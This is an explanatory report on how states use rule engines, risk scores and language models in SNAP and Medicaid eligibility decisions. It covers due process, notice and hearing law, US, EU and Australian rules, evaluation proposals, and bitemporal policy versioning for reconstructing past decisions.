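# Explainable policy versions, human escalation and appeal in AI-assisted public benefit eligibility decisions

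## How a benefit decision is made and where AI enters it

Public benefit programmes help people pay for food or health care, or replace part of a lost wage, under conditions set by legislators. Before a person receives a benefit, an agency must make an eligibility determination, the official decision on whether the person qualifies and for how much. Caseworkers make these decisions with software, which for decades did little more than apply written rules to the figures they typed in. Some agencies have now added tools that rank cases by risk, read scanned documents or answer questions about policy. Officials and reporters call nearly all of it AI.

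The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, is the largest food aid programme in the United States, and states are testing many of these tools in it. SNAP gives roughly 36 million people grocery money on a debit card. States take and decide applications, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supervises. The federal government has historically paid for the food.

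### From application to renewal

An application begins with a list of people. In Michigan, everyone who lives together and buys and prepares food together belongs to one household group, and the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services (2025) looks at the whole group's income, assets and expenses. An applicant who lists a flatmate who cooks separately, or leaves off a grown son who eats with the family, has therefore changed the result before anyone checks their income. A caseworker may catch the error if another record contradicts the form. Delay is the other common failure at this stage, and applicants notice it themselves. Route Fifty (2024) reported that Georgia had more than 46,000 SNAP applications waiting.

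Next the household sends proof, such as pay stubs and rent receipts, and the agency compares it with wage records and other databases. A clerk can mistype a figure, scanning software can misread one, and a wage database can be months out of date. A worker who can see both the pay stub and the entered figure can spot a misreading, but the household usually can't because it never sees the figure in the system. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a USDA memo to state agencies, lists tools of this sort, including Kentucky's, which scans documents into the eligibility system and leaves a worker to attach them to the right case.

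A SNAP household gets the maximum amount for its size less 30% of its net income (income after certain deductions), so a $100 error in monthly net income generally changes the benefit by $30. An error in the software's rules is harder to see because every affected case looks normal. Congress changed many SNAP rules in July 2025. Agri-Pulse reported that Joy Bivens, a county official in Columbus, Ohio, told members of Congress that the state's system could not take in the changes quickly, so staff had to do far more by hand. A rule's effective date, when it begins to apply in law, can therefore fall well before anyone updates the software.

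A rule can even take effect before anyone explains it. States had a grace period of 120 days in which mistakes under the new rules would not count against them. USDA counted the period from 4 July 2025, the day of enactment, but issued its first guidance on 29 August and its guidance on non-citizens two months after that, which left states one day to make the non-citizen changes. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered USDA to give states 120 days from the guidance instead, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). Applicants could hardly ever notice that the software is applying last month's rule, though a caseworker who follows policy closely might.

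An official then makes the determination, which is an adverse action if it denies, reduces, suspends or ends a benefit. The official may have accepted a wrong figure or misread a rule, and agencies often make such mistakes. State agencies, rather than households, were at fault for more than half of the money overpaid in fiscal 2023, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026). A second reader could catch the mistake before the agency pays, but few cases get one.

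A household's best chance to check the agency's work comes with the notice, the letter or message that gives the decision, the reasons and how to challenge it. The household can check the work properly only if the notice includes the figures and the rule. Some notices now go out with very little human involvement. In Texas, a bot compares state death records and Social Security data with the eligibility system. When it finds a perfect match for a one-person household, it updates the case, which triggers a notice of adverse action. If the death record is wrong, the living recipient is probably the only person who could spot the error.

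After approval, the household must report changes and renew its benefits, typically after six or 12 months. Forgetting to report that someone has moved in or out is a typical household error, according to Vollers's Stateline article *Red states target SNAP fraud, errors under threat of costly federal penalties*. Other households miss a form and lose benefits they still qualify for. This is a procedural denial, which results from missing paperwork or a missed step rather than ineligibility. Bots in Illinois and New Mexico process reports that declare no change and pass the rest to a worker.

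Separately from this sequence, each state draws a random sample of cases every month for quality control reviewers to re-examine. FOX 5 New York reported that about 50,000 cases a year are reviewed this way and that roughly half get a second, federal review. The state must then make up any underpayment and recover any overpayment. Quality control on this scale can estimate how accurate a state is, but it will seldom fix an error in a particular family's case.

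### Rules, scores and language models

What the agency can tell a family about a decision depends a good deal on the kind of software used to make it. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government systems into five classes by what they allow officials and citizens to do: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. Three broader classes are enough for benefits work: hand-coded rules, scores learned from data, and language models.

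A rule engine is software that applies written rules and gives the same answer every time for the same inputs. Programmers can have it record each rule it applied and each figure it used, which gives a caseworker full reasons to copy into a notice. The people who run it may still not understand it. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over a rule-based algorithm that set hours of home care for Medicaid patients, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. Rystrøm and colleagues write that even an understandable rule can discriminate, since one that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment may shut out women who took maternity leave.

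A scoring model uses patterns in past cases to give each new case a number, such as the likelihood that the payment is wrong. Some models are simple enough for an expert to read, and for others an analyst can estimate which facts raised the score. Neither kind of explanation gives a reason for an adverse action, because resembling past cases with errors does not show that this household's rent, for example, was recorded incorrectly. The reason has to come from a person who opens the file and finds the mistake.

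The share of flagged files that turn out to be fine depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases contain an error, and a tool flags 80 of them along with one in ten of the 900 sound ones. Staff then have 170 flagged cases, of which 90 are sound. The share of sound cases is higher when the tool looks for fraud, which is much rarer than error, as Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, noted in News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A lower cut-off score finds more errors but also flags more sound cases. The health law scholar Michelle Mello and her co-author Himaja Nagireddy argue that choosing the cut-off is a value judgement that state programmes, rather than vendors, should make, in an article summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*.

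A language model is an AI system trained on text that reads and writes natural language. It can extract the gross pay from a badly scanned pay stub, or find the paragraph in a state manual that covers a student with a part-time job. In May 2026 the non-profit Code for America (2026) announced a SNAP Policy Navigator, built on Anthropic's model Claude, which caseworkers will be able to ask about federal, state and county policy. Such a model will nearly always give a well-written reason for an answer when asked, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer. Answers can also vary between runs and between versions. A pointer to a line on the pay stub or a paragraph of the manual is more useful to a caseworker than the model's stated reason, because she can read the source herself and cite it in the notice on her own authority.

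USDA's memo distinguishes slightly differently between kinds of technology. States need only notify the department about listed kinds of bots that follow fixed rules. They need advance approval for AI, and their request must explain, among other things, how they will audit the technology's individual actions when someone appeals.

### What an error costs a state

The sampled reviews feed into each state's payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of the benefit dollars issued. USDA (2026) announced in June that the national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of that and underpayments 1.33. Most of the errors counted are honest mistakes by households, caseworkers and programmers, and the rate does not measure fraud.

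The 2025 budget law (H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act) requires states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more to pay part of their residents' SNAP benefits, in most cases from 1 October 2027. These states must pay 5% of the cost if their rate is below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more. A state may use its rate for fiscal 2025 or 2026, whichever is lower. Bergh and Rosenbaum, of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the change, count 35 states that would have to pay based on their 2025 rates.

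A small change in a state's payment error rate can greatly change what it owes. Michigan's rate was 9.89%, which puts it in the 10% band at an estimated $300 million a year. On the same spending, a rate 0.11 points higher would have meant about $450 million, and a rate under 8% about $150 million. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that, because the rate comes from a sample, a state's share will swing considerably from year to year by chance alone. Oddly, the states with the highest rates, above about 13.3%, get a delay of one or two years.

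For the design of AI tools, though, the most important feature of the rate is that it omits wrongful denials. A household that should get $300 adds $100 to the state's errors if it gets $400, but nothing if the state wrongly turns it away. Reviewers do check denials and terminations, and USDA reports them in a separate rate, but states face no comparable penalty for that rate.

### The tools in use in late 2026

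Michigan has the best-known tool. On 17 March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a state senate subcommittee that the department was using AI to read SNAP cases before payment and had done 17,500 reads in three months. Staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. Knezek also spoke of scanning "every single case", but the department is still far from doing so. At that rate it would do 70,000 reads a year, in a state where more than 1.4 million people received SNAP in July 2025.

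Reports differ on how many case reads produced the more than $150,000 in potential payment errors that Knezek cited. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* attributes the figure to about 1,500 reads, or roughly $100 a case. According to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) in Newsweek, Rebecca Plevin's Proof News investigation, *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*, attributes it to all 17,500. That would be under $9 a case. The errors are only potential, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly.

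It is also unclear exactly what kind of tool this is. The state calls it the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA, and describes a mix of AI and rule-based indicators. It runs on Google's Vertex AI, which customers can use to build either scoring models or language-model applications, so it is not clear from the platform alone how far the tool could give reasons. A spokesperson told News From The States that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision, and that applicants learn their information may go through "data matching and review processes". In July the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan requested records in a letter, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), including any federal approval, the text of any notice to applicants about AI, and documents on whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output.

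Nevada has spent about $1 million on a scoring model from the analytics company SAS. It gives cases a monthly risk score so that staff can start with those most likely to be wrong and with the most money at stake. Nevada's error rate was 6.22%, so a small improvement would let it avoid the whole penalty, which SAS put at $52 million. SAS says caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months, but it gave no figure for underpayments. Nevada says the tool has led to no wrongful denials or delays. SAS also says it will keep retraining the model as new monthly data arrive, so scores from March and June may come from different models. An agency that wants to explain a March score later has to keep the March model. West Virginia, with an error rate of 6.69%, has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully operational in early 2027.

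Florida's legislature approved $4 million for a vendor to analyse eligibility determinations with machine learning, and the state signed a contract with Executive Information Solutions on 11 September 2026. The state's preliminary error rate for fiscal 2026 rose to 14.61%, but that figure covers months up to May, before the contract was signed. It is therefore not evidence for or against the tool, although WLRN cited it in reporting that the effort appeared to have backfired.

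None of these states has published a comparison showing whether AI lowers an error rate. Other states report large drops from ordinary measures. According to the Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, Indiana funded 65 positions for a team that reviews extra cases before payment and added alerts to its system for common mistakes. The state reports a preliminary error rate of 6.06%, down from 9.77%. USDA has not yet verified the state-reported 2026 figures, which are lower than the 2025 rates in 38 states and the District of Columbia. In early December, Congress was considering postponing the 2027 deadline, and Cato cites these figures as a reason to keep it.

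### Medicaid's January deadline

States will soon have to make far more eligibility determinations for Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes. From 1 January 2027, 42 states and the District of Columbia must require many adults to show that they work or do other qualifying activities for at least 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or are exempt. States must check at application and at least every six months afterwards; Indiana and New Hampshire plan to check quarterly. Nebraska chose to begin on 1 May 2026, and Montana is to follow in July and Iowa on 1 December. Arkansas planned to start checking in July without removing anyone until January.

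*An Early Look at Policy Decisions* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the agencies done between January and March for KFF, a health policy research organisation. Six states (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) planned to use AI and 21 had not decided. Five of the six wanted it for processing documents and matching data, four for supporting eligibility staff, and three for dealing directly with enrollees. Two planned to use it to search medical claims for codes that show a person is too ill to work. The survey is now most of a year old, so some of the 21 undecided states have presumably decided since.

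Officials in the survey's focus groups thought that existing data could settle the status of 60% to 80% of current enrollees. The rest are harder, and one state said vendors' products were unlikely to help with the hardest groups, such as gig workers and homeless people. Mello and Nagireddy similarly think AI suits checks against structured records, and that language models are good at extracting facts from pay stubs and clinicians' notes, but they would be wary of using AI to decide whether someone is "medically frail", which requires judgement. They also point out that from 2029 a state whose Medicaid eligibility error rate exceeds 3% faces penalties, and that this rate counts only ineligible people whom the state kept enrolled. As in SNAP, this gives states an incentive to err toward denying benefits.

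Most of the people who lost coverage under an earlier work requirement in Arkansas lost it because they had not submitted the paperwork correctly and on time, rather than because they had failed the requirement, according to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements*. Losses under the new requirements may follow the same pattern.

### The case for the tools and the worry about them

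Workload gives officials a serious argument for using AI. The federal share of SNAP administrative costs fell from 50% to 25% on 1 October 2026, just as the rules became more complicated and the checks more frequent. A new eligibility worker often needs a year or more to become proficient. Federal regulators ordered corrective action over Georgia's backlog, and the state won approval to use AI to help its caseworkers. Accuracy also matters to families, who usually have to repay an overpayment even when the agency caused it. If staff find the mistake before the money goes out, the family avoids that debt.

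Critics mostly accept this but worry about what the tools will look for. The ACLU of Michigan argues that penalizing wrongful payments but not wrongful denials creates an incentive to err toward denial, and that the risk is greatest in complex cases and for people with limited English. Gilman asks how thoroughly the state tested its tool. Experience with MiDAS, a rule-based Michigan system that wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, shapes the whole discussion.

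I think the incentive is the stronger of these worries, because it would exist even if the software worked well. Arizona has removed hundreds of thousands of people from SNAP in a year and a half, citing the need to lower its error rate, and KJZZ's *DES projects Arizona won't avoid federal penalties caused by SNAP changes* (2026) attributes none of this to AI. A highly accurate tool that looks only for overpayments would also push a state toward removing people. A state could guard against that by having its tool also look for underpayments and doubtful denials, and by publishing the results.

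An agency that uses any of this software in its decisions needs five things to keep those decisions lawful and correctable. It needs dated versions of its policy that staff can explain, and records that let someone reconstruct a past decision. It needs officials with the authority, time and information to change an outcome, and appeals and corrections that work. It also needs a backup procedure for deciding cases and paying benefits while a system is down.

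## What the law requires of an automated benefit decision

Judges and legislators wrote most of the law on automated benefit decisions before the automation existed, with caseworkers in mind. It applies whether a caseworker, a rule engine or a language model produces the result. Newer rules aimed at AI cover fewer systems. USDA's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) left out software that only follows rules people have written, and the European Union's AI Act (2024) has a similar exclusion. Michigan's MiDAS would probably have fallen outside both because it was rule-based, but the constitutional guarantee of due process still protected everyone it accused.

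Two European laws matter here, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR has governed the use of personal data since 2018, with or without AI. The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A tool with a narrow procedural job, such as sorting scanned documents, can fall outside that class. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027.

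### Goldberg, Mathews and an automated denial

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments before giving them a hearing. The state already offered a hearing afterwards, but the Court thought that was too late for someone who might be eligible and had nothing else to live on. It required timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to speak in person and question adverse witnesses, and an impartial official who had not made the original decision. That official had to rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons for the decision.

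Suppose an agency's software finds a wage record for a mother who left that job in March, and the agency proposes to end her benefits. Under *Goldberg*, it has to tell her what it thinks she earns, and where, while the payments continue. At the hearing it has to produce the record; a risk score alone would hardly help its case. She can answer with a letter from the employer. Because she can't cross-examine a database, the agency needs to send someone who knows where the entry came from and which rule the software applied to it. Arkansas would have struggled to find such a person for its home-care algorithm.

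*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the requirement flexible. George Eldridge lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and the Court held that he had no right to a hearing before the benefits stopped. Judges now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Eldridge lost partly because disability benefits do not depend on need and partly because the Court considered medical reports more reliable than testimony about someone's circumstances. SNAP and most Medicaid coverage go to people with low incomes, so those cases look more like *Goldberg*.

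In a hypothetical example of the test, software recommends ending benefits for 1,000 households a month. Each household receives $300 a month, and a wrongful termination takes two months to correct. Having a caseworker review every file costs $15 a case, or $15,000, and catches 80% of the mistakes. If 50 of the recommendations are wrong, the review saves 40 households $600 each, or $24,000. If only five are wrong, it saves four households a total of $2,400. Courts do not simply compare these totals, and $600 for food matters far more to a poor household than to the state. Even so, the case for the review depends heavily on the error rate, which the agency cannot know unless it has tested the software.

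The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection as people already receiving benefits, although most federal appeals courts that have considered the question say they do. The question matters less for SNAP and Medicaid, because federal regulations give applicants a right to a hearing anyway.

### Reasons a household can check

Federal rules require a state to give a household notice at least 10 days before reducing or ending its SNAP benefits, counted from the day of mailing (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025; eCFR, *Notice of adverse action*). The notice must explain, in easily understandable language, the proposed action, the reason for it and the right to a fair hearing, and give a telephone number. It must also explain whether benefits can continue during an appeal and that the household may have to repay them.

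Medicaid's notice rule is stricter than SNAP's in requiring the agency to give specific reasons and cite the regulation that supports the action. Under SNAP's rule, a letter reading "your income is over the limit" arguably gives a reason, but the household can't tell from it which income the agency counted or which month's limit it used. A rule engine's record of its steps could supply both. Neither programme's rule requires the agency to tell people that it used software or AI in the decision.

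The EU's GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company had used and how, in terms she could understand. Sending her the formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

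The case concerned a private company, but the same provision binds public authorities. For a benefits agency, the explanation the Court suggested would be something like "with €120 a month less income you would have qualified". A rule engine can produce this explanation reliably, because the agency can change one figure and run the calculation again. A language model may give different answers on the same figures, so a single rerun is weak evidence that the changed figure altered the outcome.

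The AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions made by software and decisions made by people who relied on its output.

### A hearing, and benefits in the meantime

A SNAP household has 90 days to ask for a fair hearing. Federal rules then require the state to hold the hearing, decide and notify the household within 60 days, according to a State of Connecticut (2020) hearing decision. If a local office holds the hearing, the Code of Federal Regulations allows 45 days, and another 45 for an appeal to the state. Medicaid agencies ordinarily have 90 days to reach a decision.

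Many households can keep their benefits while they wait for a decision, which can take two months. According to State of Connecticut guidance, a SNAP household that requests a hearing within 10 days of the notice keeps receiving its previous amount unless it declines continued benefits. If it loses, it generally has to repay the difference, which probably deters some people. Medicaid enrollees have a similar right if they request a hearing before the change takes effect.

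Many of the decisions automated systems make fall under the exceptions to continued benefits during an appeal. SNAP approves a household for a fixed period, and continued benefits stop when that period ends, so a household that a computer wrongly rejects at renewal gets nothing while it waits for a hearing. First-time applicants also get nothing while they wait. Medicaid coverage, by contrast, continues at renewal until the agency acts to end it. In California's version of SNAP, benefits can also stop if the agency cut them off over a missing semi-annual report and the household admits it didn't send one, according to CalFresh Guide's *Continuing benefits while waiting for a fair hearing*. Many procedural denials presumably fall under this exception.

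A further exception covers mass changes, in which a government alters rules or amounts for many households at once. Benefits then continue only if the household argues that the agency miscalculated them or misapplied the rule. A household would have good grounds to argue this if software applied a new rule before its effective date. But the household has to realise that the date is the problem, and a SNAP notice need not mention the date.

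Under the 2025 budget law, a state that can't confirm that someone meets Medicaid's new work requirement must send a notice and allow 30 days to prove compliance or an exemption. People already enrolled stay covered during that time. The state must then check whether they qualify on some other basis before it ends their coverage with the usual notice and right to a hearing.

### Who has to make the decision

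In the United States, the requirement for a human decision-maker grew out of hiring law. After the Social Security Act of 1935, late payments and political appointments in state agencies led Congress to require states to choose their staff on merit from 1939. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces how this became merit staffing, the rule that civil servants make eligibility determinations. Congress added a version of this rule to the food stamp programme in 1977. Today the statute requires merit hiring for staff who certify applicants, and the regulation reserves certification and interviews for those staff.

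Neither provision mentions software. A study that USDA commissioned in 2023 read the regulation as requiring a merit worker to make "the final decision on every case", although, as Ho and colleagues point out, the regulation does not contain the words "final decision". Federal guidance on unemployment insurance is even less clear. A 2021 letter from the Department of Labor reserves the analysis of facts for merit staff and bars states from using automated systems to determine fraud or overpayments. But the department's 2012 handbook accepts automated determinations on some issues as long as the facts lead to only one conclusion. Medicaid's regulators wrote in 2013 that government agencies must determine eligibility because doing so is an inherently governmental function.

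SNAP's merit staffing rule may soon loosen. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (May 2026) invited states to propose demonstration projects in which staff outside the merit system certify households, while the department reviews the requirement against new federal personnel guidance. These projects change who may certify households and do not address what software may do. But merit staffing is the main federal rule that puts a civil servant between SNAP software and a household, so weakening it would also affect the use of AI.

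In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid this rule by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. A German credit agency's score had led a bank to refuse a loan, and the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits score that caseworkers nearly always follow would probably fall under Article 22. To show otherwise, an agency would need records of how often caseworkers depart from the score.

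One of the exceptions to this right is important for benefits: national legislation can authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. Germany's social code, for example, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision when nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems even where automation is lawful. An agency will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it), override the output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. The SNAP and Medicaid rules contain no comparable power to stop a system.

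In Australia, a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, set out this requirement in *Automated decision making* (March 2026). OPC also counts software that only recommends, summarises or matches data as automated decision making, but does not require express authority for it. The authorising legislation must also nominate a person by position, usually a minister or a department's most senior official, and treat the computer's decision as theirs. Agencies must seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before proposing to automate anything that involves judgement, such as deciding whether a person has made reasonable efforts.

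Nominating a senior official establishes who is answerable for the decision in court, but does not require anyone to have reviewed the file. The document is also only guidance for officials preparing legislation, and OPC warns them that it is not a full statement of the law.

### Approval, notification and the 2024 guidance

USDA's February 2025 memo determines what a state must do before it automates any part of SNAP. Whether the state must notify USDA or get its approval depends more on what the tool does than on whether it counts as AI.

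| What the state wants to use | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Automation of the kinds listed in the memo: chatbots and voice agents that answer general questions or take reports, document scanning, bots that prepare a case for a worker or process a "no change" report | Notify USDA of a major change |
| Other AI, other unlisted automation, and tools that flag records for review beyond standard processing | Get USDA's approval first |
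| Unlisted automation that would apply policy outside the regulations | Request a waiver |
| Unlisted automation that would conflict with the Food and Nutrition Act | Request a demonstration project, with a robust evaluation and no added cost |

The case-reading tool in Michigan and the risk score in Nevada both select cases for extra review, so they appear to need approval. A purely rule-based tool with the same job would need it too. The Texas bot that matches death records needs only notification, even though it can trigger a notice of adverse action without a worker's involvement. It is less clear what happens when a state replaces a simple chatbot with a language model that does the same job, because the memo lists chatbots by function and does not say how they work. Ho and colleagues add that a change affecting less than 5% of a state's applicants or participants does not generally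 count as major.

The notification requirement comes from a regulation, but the approval procedure for AI comes from the memo, which carries USDA's standard warning that guidance lacks the force of law. A state that ignored the procedure would risk trouble with USDA, which funds its benefits, but a household probably could not sue over it.

The memo replaced more ambitious federal guidance. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 told the two main benefits departments to advise states on automated systems, and both published their advice on 29 April 2024. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) issued a plan that included appeals of denials to human reviewers, and USDA issued its framework. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and Ho and colleagues now cite USDA's text from a web archive.

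The change had less legal effect than it might seem, because USDA had presented most of the framework as recommendations. The requirements for notices, hearings and merit staffing came from older rules that remained in force. States lost detailed advice on how to make human review meaningful. The framework called for a trained worker to validate every recommended denial, and USDA specified that monitoring a batch run was not enough. Staff who used a tool to calculate benefits should also learn to calculate them without it. Agencies should watch for automation bias under real working conditions and stop using the AI if workers accepted its output without scrutiny. They should also be able to switch it off quickly through a setting and have staff trained to work without it. The 2025 memo repeats none of this advice, although it does ask states how they will monitor a tool's accuracy.

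### Records

SNAP's regulations require case files detailed enough for a reviewer to judge whether a determination was reasonable and accurate. States must keep the files for three years, and a household may inspect the documents the agency will use at its hearing. Medicaid agencies must record the facts essential to each determination and the basis for it. These regulations can be read to cover automated decisions, since a reviewer can hardly judge a calculation without knowing which version of the rules produced it. But they don't mention software versions, model versions or prompts, and an agency could keep every pay stub and still be unable to rerun the decision.

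The AI Act sets more explicit requirements for the system itself. High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the agencies using them must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law requires longer. Six months is short for a benefits appeal. On SNAP's timetable, a household that took its full 90 days to appeal and waited 60 for a decision would use up five of those months before reaching a court. The logs record how the system behaved, but may not include the policy version it applied.

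### Evaluation as due process

None of these texts can show whether agencies comply with them. The evidence on compliance is poor even for ordinary processing. Ho and colleagues cite federal reviews from 2023 in which nearly half of SNAP denials were improper or lacked adequate notice. That figure includes correct denials with inadequate notices, so it does not mean that half the families were eligible. Still, it shows that a detailed notice rule, decades old, had not produced reliable notices.

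Ho and colleagues, who include a former leader of the Labor Department's unemployment modernisation work, conclude that agencies should have to test AI tools. They start from the second *Mathews* factor, the risk of a wrongful denial. An agency that has never tested a tool doesn't know this risk, so neither it nor a court can weigh it against the cost of a safeguard. They infer that adopting untested AI probably violates due process. They also think that it is probably arbitrary under administrative law, which expects agencies to consider important aspects of a problem, and that it is hard to reconcile with procurement rules on testing purchases. The tests they propose would compare the tool with the existing human service, be more demanding when the stakes are higher, and continue after launch.

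Ho and colleagues show that this is feasible, using the US tax agency's telephone help line as an example. Government auditors began making test calls in the 1970s, and the agency built its own test system in 1988. When the agency tried software to guide staff through taxpayers' questions, early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. Auditors then found that the agency had not checked whether staff were using the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused more money until the agency did further tests. By 2023 the agency reported that about 90% of its answers on tax law were correct. Ho and colleagues found no equivalent public figures for the lines that serve SNAP or unemployment claimants.

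The argument is an attractive reading of *Mathews* and has support in the opinion, where the Court wrote that the risk of error in the general run of cases should shape procedure. But the Court also remarked that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness. The parties had offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no existing law contains an explicit, binding duty to evaluate, and that courts have been reluctant to impose one. In the federal litigation over MiDAS, the judges concentrated on the notices and appeals and paid little attention to the software's design.

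The paper also raises a fairness problem. If only AI needs testing, an agency can avoid the expense by keeping a human process that nobody has measured and that may be worse. The paper proposes allowing small pilots with fallback procedures and letting agencies measure the human baseline while the pilot runs. That seems sensible, but making it happen everywhere would take legislation or new federal rules, and probably money.

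Testing can't replace individual protections. A tool with a measured error rate of 2% still makes the wrong decision for 20 of every 1,000 households, and those households need notice and a hearing. Ho and colleagues doubt that appeals do much to improve accuracy across the system, which is a good reason to have both testing and individual protections.

### The scrutable state

The legal scholar Caputo is more optimistic about AI in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). He argues that government has become too complicated for courts, legislators and the public to follow, and that AI could make it easier to review, or "scrutable". Benefits are his easiest case because officials apply fairly definite criteria to large numbers of people. A claimant could get an explanation of which evidence fell short and what would help on appeal, instead of a form letter. A court order that corrects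 a central system also improves every later decision, whereas overturning one examiner's mistake may not change even that examiner's next case.

Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on each AI system with its purpose, test results, monitoring plan and a log of every change. An update that materially altered outcomes would require notice and an explanation, because it amounts to changing the rule. In Nevada, where SAS plans to keep retraining the risk model, routine retraining would not require notice, but a version that suddenly flagged far more large families would. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if an independent auditor had confirmed that the agency met set audit standards. Claimants could still win by pointing to a specific flaw.

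Language models could plausibly give better explanations, but that depends on where the reason comes from. Caputo accepts that a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and wants agencies to check each explanation against the record. A simpler protection in benefits work is to have a rule engine or a caseworker make the decision, and to use the language model only to put the recorded reason into plain words. Errors in the letter are then easy to find by comparing it with the record.

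The central correction he describes also carries a risk, because one faulty update can harm every household the system handles that month, while a careless examiner would have harmed only a few. The audit presumption raises a related worry. An audit assesses the system as a whole, and a good average does not help a family disputing one wage record. If judges extended the presumption from the software to individual decisions, claimants would be worse off than under *Goldberg*.

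Caputo bases his proposal on the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, but states decide eligibility for SNAP and Medicaid. Bringing his system file into a hearing in Michigan or Nevada would require state legislation or new conditions from USDA and HHS.

Caputo acknowledges that his proposal depends on auditing costs rising more slowly than the complexity of the systems, so that one good audit can serve thousands of decisions. If costs rise as fast as complexity, he writes, the file becomes another layer of paperwork and the proposal fails.

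## Rebuilding a past decision from dated policy versions

Explaining an old denial requires working out from stored records what the agency decided on a past date, from which facts and under which rules. This is called point-in-time reconstruction, and it depends on policy versions. A policy version is the set of rules, amounts and instructions in force for a stated period, stored under its own identifier. The methods for reconstruction come from database design and rule-based software. Language models make it harder because nobody can reliably recalculate their output later.

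### Two dates for every rule

A new income limit takes effect on one date and reaches the software on another. USDA publishes each year's SNAP limits as PDFs rather than machine-readable data, according to the Digital Government Hub, an online library on benefits technology. USDA issued the 2023 amounts on 9 August 2022. Each state then has to enter the figures into its eligibility system, and may do so late.

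Bitemporal databases handle this by storing two periods for each fact. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) defines valid time as the time when a fact was true in the real world, and transaction time as the time when the database stored or changed it. Each period includes its first day and excludes its last, so if one version of a limit ends on 1 October and the next begins that day, only the new version covers that date. When a fact changes, the database closes the old entry and adds a new one without erasing anything.

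The following example is invented. An income limit for a single person rises from $1,700 to $1,760 a month on 1 October 2026, but the agency does not update its software until 20 October. On 10 October it denies a woman with an income of $1,730. After the update, a bitemporal table holds three rows:

| Row | Limit | Applies in law from | Applies in law until | In the software from | In the software until |
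|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,700 | 1 Oct 2025 | no end date | 1 Oct 2025 | 20 Oct 2026 |
| B | $1,700 | 1 Oct 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 20 Oct 2026 | still there |
| C | $1,760 | 1 Oct 2026 | no end date | 20 Oct 2026 | still there |

Row B is there because the update added the new limit and also recorded that the old one had ended on 1 October.

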